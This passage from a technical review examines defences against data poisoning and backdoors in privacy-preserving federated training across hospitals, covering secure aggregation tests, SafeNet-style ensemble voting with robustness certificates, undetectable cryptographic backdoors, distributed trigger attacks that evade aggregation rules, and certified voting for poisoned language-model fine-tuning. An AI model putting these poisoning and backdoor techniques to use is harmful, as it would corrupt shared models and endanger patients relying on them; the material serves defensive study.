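Those distances would show which hospitals have similar patients. A server that colluded with one hospital could also compare every other hospital's update with one it knew in full. With 20 clients, the leaky version saved only about one second out of 14, because both versions spend most of their time calculating distances on hidden data. Yordanov concludes that the time saved isn't worth the loss of privacy.

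The thesis measured only speed. For attack success rates, it cites the original FLAME results, which were below 5% and often zero. Those figures may not hold for the MPC version, which uses a simpler clustering algorithm and generates noise differently. FLAME also checks each round separately, so it doesn't combine evidence across rounds against a hospital that pushes the model slightly in the same direction every time.

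The following table compares the running times of the three designs. For SLVR, it adds up the times for the separate stages.

| Design | Weights | Clients | Time per round | Traffic | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLVR | 60,000 | 20 | 25 s on a local network, 207 s over a long distance | 155 MB | Three, passive security |
| SLVR | 11 million | 20 | 802 s on a local network, 4,313 s over a long distance | 11.7 GB | Three, passive security |
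| ByzSFL | 304,000 | 2 | 166 s | 128 MB uploaded per client | Two that do not collude |
| FLAME in MPC | 100,000 | 20 | 14 s on a simulated local network | 1.4 GB | Two, active security |

Over 100 rounds, SLVR would add about 22 hours to training the larger model on a local network, or five days on a long-distance one. Running some stages in parallel would shorten this, but active security and a larger validation sample would lengthen it.

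FLAME's clustering requires a distance for every pair of clients, or 190 distances for 20 hospitals and 1,225 for 50. The work also grows with the size of the model. For the earlier example of an X-ray classifier with eight million weights, 20 hospitals would need about 19 minutes and 112 gigabytes per round. The true figures are probably higher, because this type of protocol prepares random values for its multiplications in advance, and the thesis seems to count only the preparation of the noise.

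### Screening training records inside MPC

When hospitals share their scans instead of updates, the servers can test individual records. The simplest method is an outlier test. For each pixel, the servers calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over all the scans, and flag a scan if its value x satisfies

(x − μ)² > k²σ²,

where k sets how unusual a value must be. This form avoids division and square roots, which are slow in MPC. The mean requires only additions, but every pixel of every scan needs a squaring and a comparison. The reference is the pooled data itself, poison included. The servers can drop the flagged scans without revealing which ones they were.

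This test would catch the white-corner trigger on handwritten digits. If 100 of 10,000 images have a white corner and the rest have a black one, the white corners lie about ten standard deviations from the mean. But the usual limit of k = 3 would also flag any image with a white pixel where fewer than 10% of images have one. Almost every handwritten digit might have such a pixel. Raising k to 9 reduces the false alarms, but an attacker can then use a trigger that appears slightly more often in honest data.

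Principal component analysis, which Escudero and colleagues suggested as a defence, considers all the pixels together. If the columns of V are the few directions in which the images vary most, each of length 1, the servers can measure how much of an image they fail to explain:

e(x) = ‖(x − μ) − VVᵀ(x − μ)‖².

A high value marks an unusual image. The servers could also train only on the part of each image that the main directions explain. In the digit example, the analysis would probably discard the corner pixel, because its variance is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a pixel that is white in half of the images.

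Measuring how every pair of pixels varies together takes the most computation. Images of 784 pixels have about 308,000 such values, and each is a sum over the whole dataset. An X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has about 500 billion, so the hospitals would have to shrink the scans first.

Both methods examine the images and not the labels. If hospital 7 relabels ordinary urgent scans as routine, the pixels will still look normal. There also seems to be no standard solution to adapt. TU Darmstadt's undated announcement *Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks on Private Machine Learning Training* lists the design of an MPC-friendly defence against all poisoning attacks as a bachelor's thesis topic.

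### When one party teaches a false pattern

A backdoor usually depends on a trigger that honest records lack. In a contamination attack, a party instead creates a false link between an ordinary attribute and a label. Hayes and Ohrimenko give the example of a bank that teaches a shared model to reject mortgage applicants of a particular race or gender. Other banks that use the model turn those applicants away, and the dishonest bank can then take them on.

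The researchers divided each of three datasets among ten parties and let one party alter its records. When 5% of all training records were contaminated, the share of single men who a credit model predicted would default rose from 11% to 23%. A text model classified 37% of posts containing the word "computer" as being about baseball, up from zero. The shared models were still more accurate than those the parties could train alone, so honest parties had a reason to accept them.

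Honest parties hold records with the affected attribute, so a good test might reveal this attack. Hayes and Ohrimenko tried three simple ones:

- Measuring accuracy separately for each label. This was unreliable. A label can cover many kinds of record, and errors on a small group may barely change its accuracy.
- Comparing the distribution of attributes between parties. How well this works depends on the type of data. Hospitals with different patients will also differ when nobody is cheating.
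- Leaving out one party at a time and retraining. This was unreliable as well as expensive. For 20 hospitals and the largest network in the earlier timings, it would take about 77 hours with four actively secure servers.

Their alternative is adversarial training, in which two models compete. The main model f learns the task, while a second model g looks only at f's outputs and tries to guess which party each record came from. The second model minimises its own error E_g. The main model minimises

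E_f − c · E_g,

where E_f is its error on the task and c sets how much weight it gives to misleading the second model. The researchers used c = 3. A false pattern that only one party's data contains can reveal where a record came from, so the main model has an incentive not to learn it.

On census records, adversarial training reduced contamination to nearly the level of a model trained on one honest party's data, without lowering overall accuracy. It also reduced contamination when the attacker controlled seven of the ten parties. In another test, the researchers divided the records among nine parties by occupation. With adversarial training, the success rate for guessing which party a record belonged to fell from 64% to 19%, compared with 11% for random guessing, while the model's accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 70.9%.

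The researchers also proved that if f's outputs contain no information about the party, the outputs are statistically independent of the contamination. However, f can still learn a harmful rule from one party's data. For example, if half of every hospital's scans are urgent, hospital 7 could submit 500 scans with a white mark, all labelled "routine", and 500 without it, all labelled "urgent". The model's answers for hospital 7 would be half urgent and half routine, like those for every other hospital. They would give g little information about which hospital the scans came from, even though f may have learned that the mark means "routine".

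The method can also suppress true patterns found in only one hospital's data, such as the signs of a rare disease. A drop of 0.6 percentage points in overall accuracy could hide a much larger drop for a small group of patients. The experiments assumed a trusted central server, but the hospitals would have to train both models inside MPC, which could roughly double the work.

### How often honest hospitals fail the test

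Tests that look for unusual contributions will sometimes reject honest ones. Choi and colleagues showed this by adding clients with photographs of house numbers to a group that was training on handwritten digits. The new clients' updates were longer than the rest. Norm bounds set from the old digit data rejected them all, and a bound based on the median had the same problem. SLVR adapted well, but only after the researchers had switched off its own norm bound for this test. About a sixth of the clients had the new kind of data from the start of the change, so committees could include several of them. If a group had only one children's hospital, its committees could not include other clients with similar data.

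SLVR also excludes a fixed number of updates each round, regardless of how many participants are dishonest. If the 20 hospitals allow for three dishonest participants, the servers exclude three updates every round, or 300 over 100 rounds.

| What is really happening | Dishonest updates excluded | Honest updates excluded | Share of exclusions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is dishonest | 0 | 300 | 100% |
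| One hospital sends harmful updates, and the test always catches them | 100 | 200 | 67% |
| One hospital plants a backdoor, and its scores look like anyone else's | About 15 | About 285 | 95% |
| Three hospitals send harmful updates, and the test always catches them | 300 | 0 | 0% |

These errors do little harm if they are spread evenly across hospitals. In the third row, each honest hospital would miss about 15 of the 100 rounds. But a hospital with unusual patients may score near the bottom every time. Suppose the children's hospital's update makes the model much better on children and 0.3 points worse on adults, while a typical update makes it 0.5 points better on adults. Committees with only adult scans would keep rejecting the children's hospital and accepting a backdoored update that scores +0.5. The final model would be little better for children than if the hospital had never joined.

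FLAME can exclude even more participants, because its main group needs only 11 of the 20 hospitals. If 12 general hospitals form a tight group and eight specialist ones don't, FLAME can discard all eight.

This is hard to notice because the tests are private and nobody sees who failed. The servers could keep a hidden count of each hospital's exclusions and reveal it to that hospital at the end of training. The count would disclose a little about how the hospital's data compares with everyone else's, but it would also let the hospital object.

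### Backdoors that no test can find

Better validation data would improve many of these tests, but testing has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no practical test will detect.

The first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input, such as tiny variations in brightness, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it behaves normally. Testers who can only query the model have practically no chance of finding an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, because doing so would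 mean forging a signature.

The second construction stays hidden even from testers who can inspect the weights and the training data. It applies to certain algorithms that first transform the data with random numbers and then fit a simple model to the result. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, but replaces the random numbers with chosen ones that look random.

Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, chiefly that certain problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. They also assume that the attacker does the training. A hospital that only supplies scans to an MPC protocol doesn't control the training, because the servers run the algorithm and can draw the random numbers jointly. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction between poisoning the data and controlling the training.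 The results are more worrying when someone supplies a pretrained model, or in SafeNet, where each owner trains and submits its own model. A federated client falls in between, because it can design its update freely but the server averages that update with the others.

Neither proof rules out removing a backdoor without finding it. FLAME already uses clipping and noise for this purpose, though without a comparable proof. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) studied the problem formally in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, using an idea related to an older technique called self-correction.

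Suppose a model should answer 3x for any number x, and does so except on a secret input, 50, where it answers 0. A user who wants the answer for 50 picks a random number, say 17, and asks the model about 67 and 17 instead. The answers are 201 and 51, and the difference is 150, which is correct. The user has avoided the backdoor without knowing it was there, because the attacker could not predict which inputs the model would receive.

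This works because the correct answers follow a simple rule that connects different inputs. The formal guarantees depend on the true labels being close to a mathematically regular function, such as a linear one. Nobody knows of such a rule for deciding whether a chest X-ray is urgent.

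## Training separate models and taking a vote

A test can exclude a poisoned contribution only if it can distinguish that contribution from honest ones, and a well-hidden backdoor may make that impossible. An ensemble does not require anyone to find the poisoned contribution. The 20 hospitals train separate models, which vote on every new scan, so a poisoned model has one vote out of 20, however skilfully the attacker made it.

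With the white-corner trigger, the poisoned owner's data alone determines the weight of the corner pixel in a jointly trained logistic regression model. If the hospitals train 20 separate models instead, that weight stays at its starting value, usually at or near zero, in the 19 honest ones, so a white corner hardly affects their votes.

### How SafeNet trains and votes

In SafeNet, Chaudhari and colleagues take the vote inside MPC, which keeps the hospitals' models as private as their scans. The steps are as follows:

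1. Each hospital sets aside a random tenth of its scans for validation and trains a model on the rest, on its own computers and without encryption.
2. The hospital splits its model and its validation scans into shares and sends them to the servers.
3. The servers pool the validation scans and measure every model's accuracy on them, working only on shares. Model k gets a hidden bit, which is 1 if its accuracy is above an agreed threshold φ and 0 otherwise.
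4. To use the ensemble, a doctor's computer sends the servers shares of a new scan. The servers run every model on it. Each answer is a list with a 1 for the predicted label and a 0 for every other label. The servers multiply each list by the model's hidden bit, so a model that failed the filter adds nothing, and then add up the lists to get the vote counts.
5. The servers find the label with the most votes and send the doctor's computer the shares of that label. Nobody learns the counts, how any model voted or which models failed the filter.

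The filter removes models that perform badly, whether because of poison or because a hospital's data is unlike everyone else's. A backdoored model that is accurate on clean scans passes, but SafeNet's guarantees allow for that.

Dishonest hospitals can also exploit the filter, because they supply some of the validation scans and can mislabel them to lower honest models' scores. Suppose the threshold is 60% and honest models are right 90% of the time. If six of the 20 hospitals mislabel their validation scans, an honest model is right on 90% of the remaining 70% and scores 63%. With seven dishonest hospitals, the score drops to 58.5%, and the servers exclude the honest models.

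A lower threshold makes honest models less likely to fail. Chaudhari and colleagues often use 30%, which is reasonable with ten labels but meaningless for "urgent" and "routine", where guessing already scores 50%. They also calculate how many validation records the servers need. If the threshold is 30%, honest models are wrong 20% of the time and eight of 20 owners are dishonest, they find that 60 records give a 99% chance that no honest model fails by bad luck. But their proof covers only one honest model at a time. By the same method, a 99% chance that all 12 pass takes about 92 records, which is still very few.

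### What the vote count proves

The vote count gives a robustness certificate, which is a proven number of poisoned participants that cannot change a given prediction. Suppose the leading label has c₁ votes and the runner-up has c₂. The most damaging thing a poisoned owner can do is to take its vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After t owners have done this, the leader still wins if

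c₁ − c₂ − 2t > 0.

The largest whole number that satisfies this is

t = ⌈(c₁ − c₂)/2⌉ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If 20 owners vote 15 to 5, the lead is 10 and t is 4. Four poisoned owners could reduce the vote to 11 to 9, but it would take a fifth to produce a tie.

| Vote among 20 owners | Poisoned owners that cannot change the result |
|---|---|
| 20 to 0 | 9 |
| 15 to 5 | 4 |
| 14 to 6 | 3 |
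| 12 to 5 to 3 | 3 |
| 11 to 9 | 0 |

The hospitals assumed that up to three of them might be dishonest, so they could rely on votes of 14 to 6 or better and send the other scans to a doctor.

The hospitals see only the actual vote, which may already include votes from poisoned models. The certificate still works because replacing t poisoned models with honest ones also changes the lead by at most 2t. If the actual vote is 15 to 5 and at most four hospitals are dishonest, 20 honest hospitals would have reached the same answer.

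The certificate applies to the scan exactly as the servers receive it, including any trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting defences in general protect against backdoors as well as attacks without a trigger, provided that the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. A small mark in the corner meets this condition, but a large patch over the lungs would not.

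The proof also assumes that a poisoned owner changes only its own vote, but the filter can break this assumption. One hospital supplies a twentieth of the validation scans, so it can shift any model's score by up to five percentage points. If an honest model's score is that close to the threshold, the hospital can remove that model's vote too. The hospitals should set the threshold well below the accuracy they expect from honest models.

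SafeNet's basic prediction protocol reveals only the winning label, so a doctor wouldn't know whether the vote was 20 to 0 or 11 to 9. The servers could also compute the certificate on shares and tell the doctor only whether it is at least three. This would reveal less about the hospitals' models than the full counts would.

### Adding noise to the vote

Even the winning label reveals something about the data behind it, particularly when the vote is close. SafeNet can therefore add random noise to the vote counts before the servers pick a winner. Replacing one hospital's model would change at most two counts, by one vote each. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that adding Laplace noise with scale 2/ε therefore gives differential privacy with parameter ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

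The guarantee covers a hospital's entire dataset, whereas earlier private voting schemes protected single records. One of these, PATE, splits a central dataset among several models and adds noise to their votes. CaPC, a 2021 design by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, uses MPC to run PATE across separate organisations, but has no guarantee against poisoning.

With only 20 voters, the noise is large compared with the counts. If ε is 1, a 15-to-5 vote produces the wrong winner about 1.2% of the time, and an 11-to-9 vote about 28% of the time. Each prediction also weakens the privacy guarantee. By the simplest accounting, 100 predictions with an ε of 1 add up to an ε of 100, which is practically no protection. The hospitals could use noisy voting for a small number of important queries, but not for a classifier in daily use.

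Separate training helps privacy even without noise. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, poisoning made membership inference much stronger because the attacker's records and the target's record were in the same training set. In SafeNet, a dishonest hospital's records are never used to train another hospital's model.

### How many poisoned owners an ensemble can withstand

A certificate applies to one prediction after the vote. Before committing to SafeNet, the hospitals will also want to know how accurate it will be overall if some of them cheat.

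Suppose every honest model is wrong on a share p of new inputs, and all t poisoned models vote for the wrong answer every time. The m − t honest models add (m − t)p wrong votes on average. The ensemble is right, on average, if the wrong votes make up less than half of the total:

t + (m − t)p < m/2.

Rearranging this gives the bound that Chaudhari and colleagues prove:

t < m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)).

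For 20 owners and an error rate of 10%, the right-hand side is 20 × 0.8 / 1.8, or about 8.9, so the ensemble can withstand eight poisoned owners.

The researchers say that an ensemble within this bound classifies new inputs correctly "with high probability", but that is misleading near the limit. With eight poisoned owners, the ensemble is guaranteed a correct majority only if at most one of the 12 honest models is wrong. The table gives the exact probabilities for honest models with a 10% error rate, counting ties as errors.

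| Poisoned owners out of 20 | Chance that the ensemble is right |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 98.7% |
| 6 | 95.6% |
| 7 | 86.6% |
| 8 | 65.9% |

With seven poisoned owners, the ensemble is already less accurate than a single honest model. The theorem uses a looser estimate and guarantees only about 18% accuracy with eight. Three dishonest hospitals would do very little damage.

These figures also depend on honest models making their mistakes independently. That is rarely true, because some scans are hard for every model. In the extreme case, all the honest models are wrong on the same 10% of scans, and the ensemble can't be more than 90% accurate even if nobody cheats. The hospitals can measure how often many models are wrong together by comparing the models' mistakes on the validation scans.

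### Results on small models

Chaudhari and colleagues attacked jointly trained models, then repeated the attacks against SafeNet. The table shows the attack success rates with one poisoned owner. The low-confidence targets are images that a model is unsure about even without an attack.

| Task | Owners | Backdoor, joint training | Backdoor, SafeNet | Low-confidence targets, joint training | Low-confidence targets, SafeNet |
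|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 94% | 21% |
| All ten digits | 20 | 100% | 4% | 90% | 10% |
| Clothing | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 32% |

On the two digits, the backdoor's success rate stayed at 0% with up to nine of the 20 owners poisoned, and clean accuracy was about 99%, the same as for joint training. On clothing, SafeNet also withstood the backdoor with up to four of the ten owners poisoned. The researchers also tried a worst-case attacker who could corrupt a different set of owners for each image. On the two digits, this attacker did little better than the ordinary attacks, which suggests those were about as strong as an attack on the vote can be.

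The 32% success rate on low-confidence clothing images is more worrying because the attack required only one poisoned owner in ten. Honest models disagree about such images, so a single vote can decide the outcome. Some of these images would have been misclassified without any attack, so 32% overstates the attack's effect. Still, an attacker who can choose its victims would choose low-confidence cases, and in medical imaging these are the scans for which doctors most want a second opinion. The certificate at least identifies these cases, because it is zero when the vote is close.

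CIFAR-10 photographs were harder to classify. Ten owners started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 network, and each trained only its last layer. The ensemble was 62.8% accurate, close to the 65% achieved by training the last layer on everyone's data together. But its guaranteed accuracy was only 51.9% against one poisoned owner and 39.8% against two, because more than a third of its correct answers won by margins that two owners could overturn. The same number of voters therefore gives much less protection on a task where the models often disagree.

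SafeNet is also much faster to train. For the largest clothing network, with four actively secure servers, the MPC part took 356 seconds. Ten passes of joint training would take 39 times as long and use 36 times as much traffic. The comparison leaves out the time owners spend training their own models, but that training is ordinary and unencrypted, and they can all do it in parallel.

Checking ten models against about 6,000 validation images takes most of those 356 seconds. According to the researchers' formula, fewer than 100 images would be enough in a similar setting, so the hospitals could probably finish much sooner.

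### What the hospitals give up

Each model learns from only one hospital's data, so it is weaker than a model trained on everything. The vote makes up for much of this:

| Task | Average owner's model | SafeNet's vote |
|---|---|---|
| All ten digits | 80.1% | 89.5% |
| Income records | 77.3% | 81.4% |
| Clothing | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 54.0% | 62.8% |
| Handwriting, one writer per owner | 54.1% | 79.2% |

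In the attack tests on clothing, SafeNet was as accurate as joint training, at about 84%. But these tests used small models on easy tasks. A network that needs tens of thousands of scans would lose more accuracy if each hospital had only a few thousand. Some hospitals may also lack the equipment to train a model. SafeNet lets the servers train it for them inside MPC, but that uses up most of the time saved. When two out of ten data owners needed this help, Chaudhari and colleagues found that SafeNet was only 1.8 times as fast as joint training.

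Predictions are slower because the servers must run every model. On the clothing network, a prediction took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, and the time grows in proportion to the number of owners. The delay doesn't matter for X-rays. For larger networks, the owners can share the early layers of a pretrained model, so the servers run those layers once and run only the last layers separately for each owner. With the ResNet-50, a prediction took about a minute, and the vote added almost no time. But a backdoor in the shared layers would affect every vote.

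The most serious limitation is that the protection can fail when owners hold very different kinds of data. Chaudhari and colleagues varied how evenly the kinds of clothing were spread among ten owners. SafeNet tolerated considerable imbalance, but when most owners had only one or two kinds, the models averaged 17% accuracy on the shared validation set and SafeNet no longer protected against poisoning.

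The researchers point out that training is quick enough for owners to discover this early and switch to another method, such as ordinary MPC training. That would restore the accuracy, but the owners would again have a single model that one of them can poison.

Less extreme differences can also do harm. Only hospital 7 treats the rare lung disease, so the other 19 models were trained without examples of it and may all wrongly answer "routine". Hospital 7's correct vote would then lose by 19 to 1. The certificate for this wrong answer would be eight, nearly the highest possible, because it measures only how hard the answer is to change. Lycklama and colleagues found that norm bounds create the same conflict between blocking poison and learning from rare honest data, but voting resolves it entirely in favour of the majority.

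### Splitting the data by record or by owner

Researchers first developed vote certificates for organisations that hold all their training data in one place. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each record to one of many partitions using a hash function, which turns the record into a seemingly random but repeatable number. It then trains a model on each partition and takes a vote. Each poisoned record can affect only one model, so the vote counts give a certificate, which is a number of poisoned records that cannot change the prediction. The method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10.

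Voting would not protect the 20 hospitals if the servers pooled their scans and split them at random. Suppose hospital 7 contributes 100 poisoned scans and a hash function spreads them over 20 partitions. The chance that a given partition receives none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so nearly every model would train on some poisoned scans. SafeNet keeps each owner's records together, so hospital 7 can poison all of its scans and still affect only one vote.

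For central datasets, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger certificates than earlier methods by using each record in several models, according to a fixed pattern. Cleverer splitting may not help much more. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any learning method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided each model learns from as little data as possible. This favours starting from a pretrained model, which usually needs fewer examples.

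*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of linked records, where one record can influence how a model treats another. The certificate still holds if each poisoned item affects a limited number of partitions, but it weakens as that number rises. If every poisoned source could affect two of the hospitals' models, a 15-to-5 vote would withstand only two sources instead of four. The hospitals should therefore check whether they share any sources, such as a company that labels scans for several of them.

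### Training in groups

Owners with too little data for a good model of their own could train in groups, with one vote per group. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, do this with overlapping groups. They train many federated models, each on a random selection of k of the n clients, and take a vote. If m clients are malicious, the share of possible groups that contain at least one of them is

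1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. In the worst case, every one of those groups switches its vote from the leader to the runner-up. The leader is therefore safe only if its lead, as a share of all votes, is more than twice this figure.

The table works this out for three dishonest hospitals among 20.

| Hospitals per group | Possible groups | Groups with a dishonest member | Lead needed |
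|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15% | More than 30 points |
| 2 | 190 | 28% | More than 57 points |
| 3 | 1,140 | 40% | More than 81 points |
| 4 | 4,845 | 51% | Impossible |

Larger groups produce better models, but more of those groups include at least one of the three dishonest hospitals. With four hospitals per group, over half of the groups do, so even a unanimous vote cannot rule out that the dishonest hospitals changed the result. The method suits large populations much better. With 1,000 clients and 500 models trained on ten clients each, Cao and colleagues certified 88% accuracy on handwritten digits against 20 malicious clients. Because they trained only a sample of the possible groups, that guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

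With one client per group, the certificate is the same as SafeNet's. Chaudhari and colleagues compared the two methods on handwriting from 100 owners, with groups of two and four, and SafeNet consistently had higher certified accuracy. They limited both methods to 100 models so that predictions would take about the same time. This limit favours SafeNet somewhat, because the certificate for overlapping groups can improve when the defender trains models on more groups.

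Groups that don't overlap avoid this problem, because each dishonest client then affects only one vote. FLCert assigns clients to such groups at random, but random groups can be badly unbalanced when clients have different data. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) instead makes every group as varied as possible. Each client trains briefly and sends its update to the server, which uses the updates to estimate which clients have similar data. The server then builds each group by taking one client from each set of similar clients.

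The test used 100 clients of five types, each type holding only two of the ten digits. With 50 images per client, this method and random grouping were both about 90% accurate without an attack. This method kept certified accuracy above 80% with up to five malicious clients and above 60% with up to nine, while random grouping did so with up to two and three, respectively. Grouping similar clients together gave only 27% accuracy even without an attack, because no model learned to tell all the digits apart.

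This suggests a partial answer to SafeNet's trouble with unequal data, but the published method doesn't suit the hospitals. The server has to see each client's update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. An attacker could also shape its first update to influence which group it joins. And once attackers are in half of the groups, mixing clients carefully no longer helps. In the tests with 20 groups and ten or more attackers, Nakada and colleagues' method sometimes did worse than random grouping, because it placed each attacker in a different group while random assignment put some together.

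The hospitals could avoid the first two problems by forming groups from public facts, such as which of them treat children. With five groups of four, even a unanimous vote is certified against at most two dishonest hospitals. They would need at least seven groups to withstand three, so each group could have only two or three members. Secure aggregation hides less in such a small group, because a dishonest member can subtract its own update from the total.

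### Votes or averages

A model usually gives a probability for each label, and a vote counts only the label with the highest one. Averaging the probabilities would use more information, but it gives more weight to models whose probabilities are more extreme. Suppose 19 clean models each give "urgent" a probability of 52%, and the poisoned model gives it 0%. The average is 49.4%, so the poisoned model alone changes the answer. In a vote, "urgent" would win 19 to 1.

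*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies how to make averaging safer. Each client keeps its own model and answers every query from a central server, but some clients send false probabilities. The researchers tested the median of the probabilities and the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values. They also trained a small neural network to combine the answers under simulated attacks. The table shows the lowest accuracy across six attacks when four of 17 clients were corrupt.

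| Data | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 labels) | 24.6% | 27.8% | 27.2% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 labels) | 39.3% | 41.7% | 44.9% | 49.6% |
| News articles, 4 labels | 54.9% | 53.2% | 55.3% | 77.5% |

The median and trimmed mean helped surprisingly little. Dhasade and colleagues prove that a trimmed mean is reliable when the leading label is well ahead or the honest models largely agree. Otherwise, the trimmed mean can be very close to the honest models' average and still favour a different label. A narrow lead and disagreement among models also weaken a vote certificate.

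The trained network did much better, but it needs labelled data at the server, and running it on shares would add to the servers' work. The measured accuracy also depends on the attacks the researchers tried, while a vote count gives a proven bound for each prediction. In SafeNet, the owners also hand over their models before anyone submits a query, so a dishonest hospital can't later change its answers for particular patients.

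### Larger models

Certified voting now works on small language models. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 training examples into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-weight model on each to choose the right software tool for a request. For half of the certificates, an attacker would need to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble choose a different valid tool. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

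Training all 500 copies took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but running them one after another took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers made answers up to six times faster, but reduced the accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

Longer answers are harder to certify because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If poison changes one token, the rest of the answer may change too. Ghitu and Wicker tested ensembles of 20 models (the same number as the hospitals) trained on examples of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how often the vote guaranteed even the first token.

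| Model | One altered example | Three | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion weights | 94.6% | 83.2% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 86.3% | 66.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion weights | 91.8% | 79.7% | 22.5% |

On average, the guarantee covered about six tokens with one altered example and less than one token with nine. Ruling out a particular harmful answer is easier than guaranteeing that nothing changes. For that narrower goal, the vote alone gave guarantees of 20 to 25 tokens against one altered example and eight or nine tokens against nine altered examples.

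Voting also helped against much more poisoning than the certificates cover. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, one attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model but only 5.7% of the time against the ensemble. This protection wasn't proven, because a certificate from 20 models can cover at most nine altered examples. The researchers also list backdoors with triggers as an open problem for language models.

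Other work tries to get stronger certificates from fewer models. The standard certificate assumes that one poisoned record gives the attacker full control of a model, which is usually far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many false labels it would take to change each model's vote. When the models resisted false labels well, a few partitions gave better guarantees than a very large number of them. The calculation is exact only for extremely wide networks, and it covers only changes to labels.

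In SafeNet, it would not help against a dishonest hospital, which can submit any model and so has full control of its vote. It could help against an outsider who altered a few labels at each hospital.

None of these language models ran inside MPC. SafeNet needed about a minute to classify one photograph with a ResNet-50, and a language model has to repeat its calculation for every token. Sharing most of the layers would keep the extra work for 20 voters small, but the owners would depend on whoever supplied those layers. The results with three retrained layers suggest the owners would also lose some accuracy and some of the guarantee. For an X-ray classifier of moderate size, a minute per scan may be acceptable.

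## Poisoning spread across several participants

A norm bound limits the length of each update, and SafeNet limits each hospital to one vote. Both limits apply to each participant separately, so an attacker who reaches several hospitals can use several updates or votes. The updates may then look ordinary when checked individually but have a harmful sum, and a vote fails once the poison has reached enough of the hospitals.

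In ordinary MPC training, by contrast, the servers pool everyone's records, so 100 poisoned scans affect the model in much the same way whether one hospital supplied them all or five hospitals supplied 20 each. The attacker gains little by spreading the poison, but poisoning one hospital's records was already enough to corrupt the model.

### One trigger in four pieces

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack, in which several federated clients each plant part of a trigger. Suppose the trigger is four short white bars. Each of four clients adds a different bar to some of its images and gives those images the attacker's label. No client trains on the whole trigger, but the attacker later uses all four bars together to activate the backdoor in the shared model.

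The researchers claimed that splitting the trigger among attackers makes a backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than giving one attacker the whole trigger. They tested this on loan records and three image datasets. In one test on handwritten digits, each attacker took part once and scaled up its update by a factor of 100. Fifty rounds later, the split trigger still worked 89% of the time, compared with 21% for the whole trigger. The split attack also got past RFA, an aggregation rule that replaces the average with a kind of median, and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are too alike.

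A norm bound would have stopped updates that were 100 times too large. But Xie and colleagues also found that splitting the trigger worked better when the attackers took part in every round and built up the backdoor gradually, which a bound does not prevent. If they were right, three colluding hospitals could do more damage by dividing up a trigger than by all using the same one.

### Four attackers or four pieces

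Xie and colleagues had both attacks change about the same number of pixels in total, but the split attack used four clients and the other used one. Four clients submit more poisoned updates, so the experiment could not separate the effect of splitting the trigger from the effect of adding attackers. In *SoK*, a November preprint, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the whole trigger.

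Lian and colleagues made this comparison in 875 training runs. In most of them, the attacker controlled up to four of 100 clients, and ten clients took part in each round. The table shows average attack success rates on CIFAR-10 photographs when the attacker's clients took part in every one of 20 rounds and then left.

| Attack | After the last attack round | After 100 more honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
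| One attacker, whole trigger | 74.0% | 15.8% |
| Four attackers, whole trigger | 92.0% | 32.0% |
| Four attackers, one piece each | 92.4% | 26.0% |

The extra attackers had a large effect on the success rate, and splitting the trigger had very little. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every repeat of every setting measured, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. When both attacks were tuned equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

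The tuning matters because a split trigger can need more local training than a whole one. On small networks, with settings chosen to suit the whole trigger, the split attack did up to 56 points worse and often failed to plant a backdoor. The gap disappeared when the attackers trained for longer.

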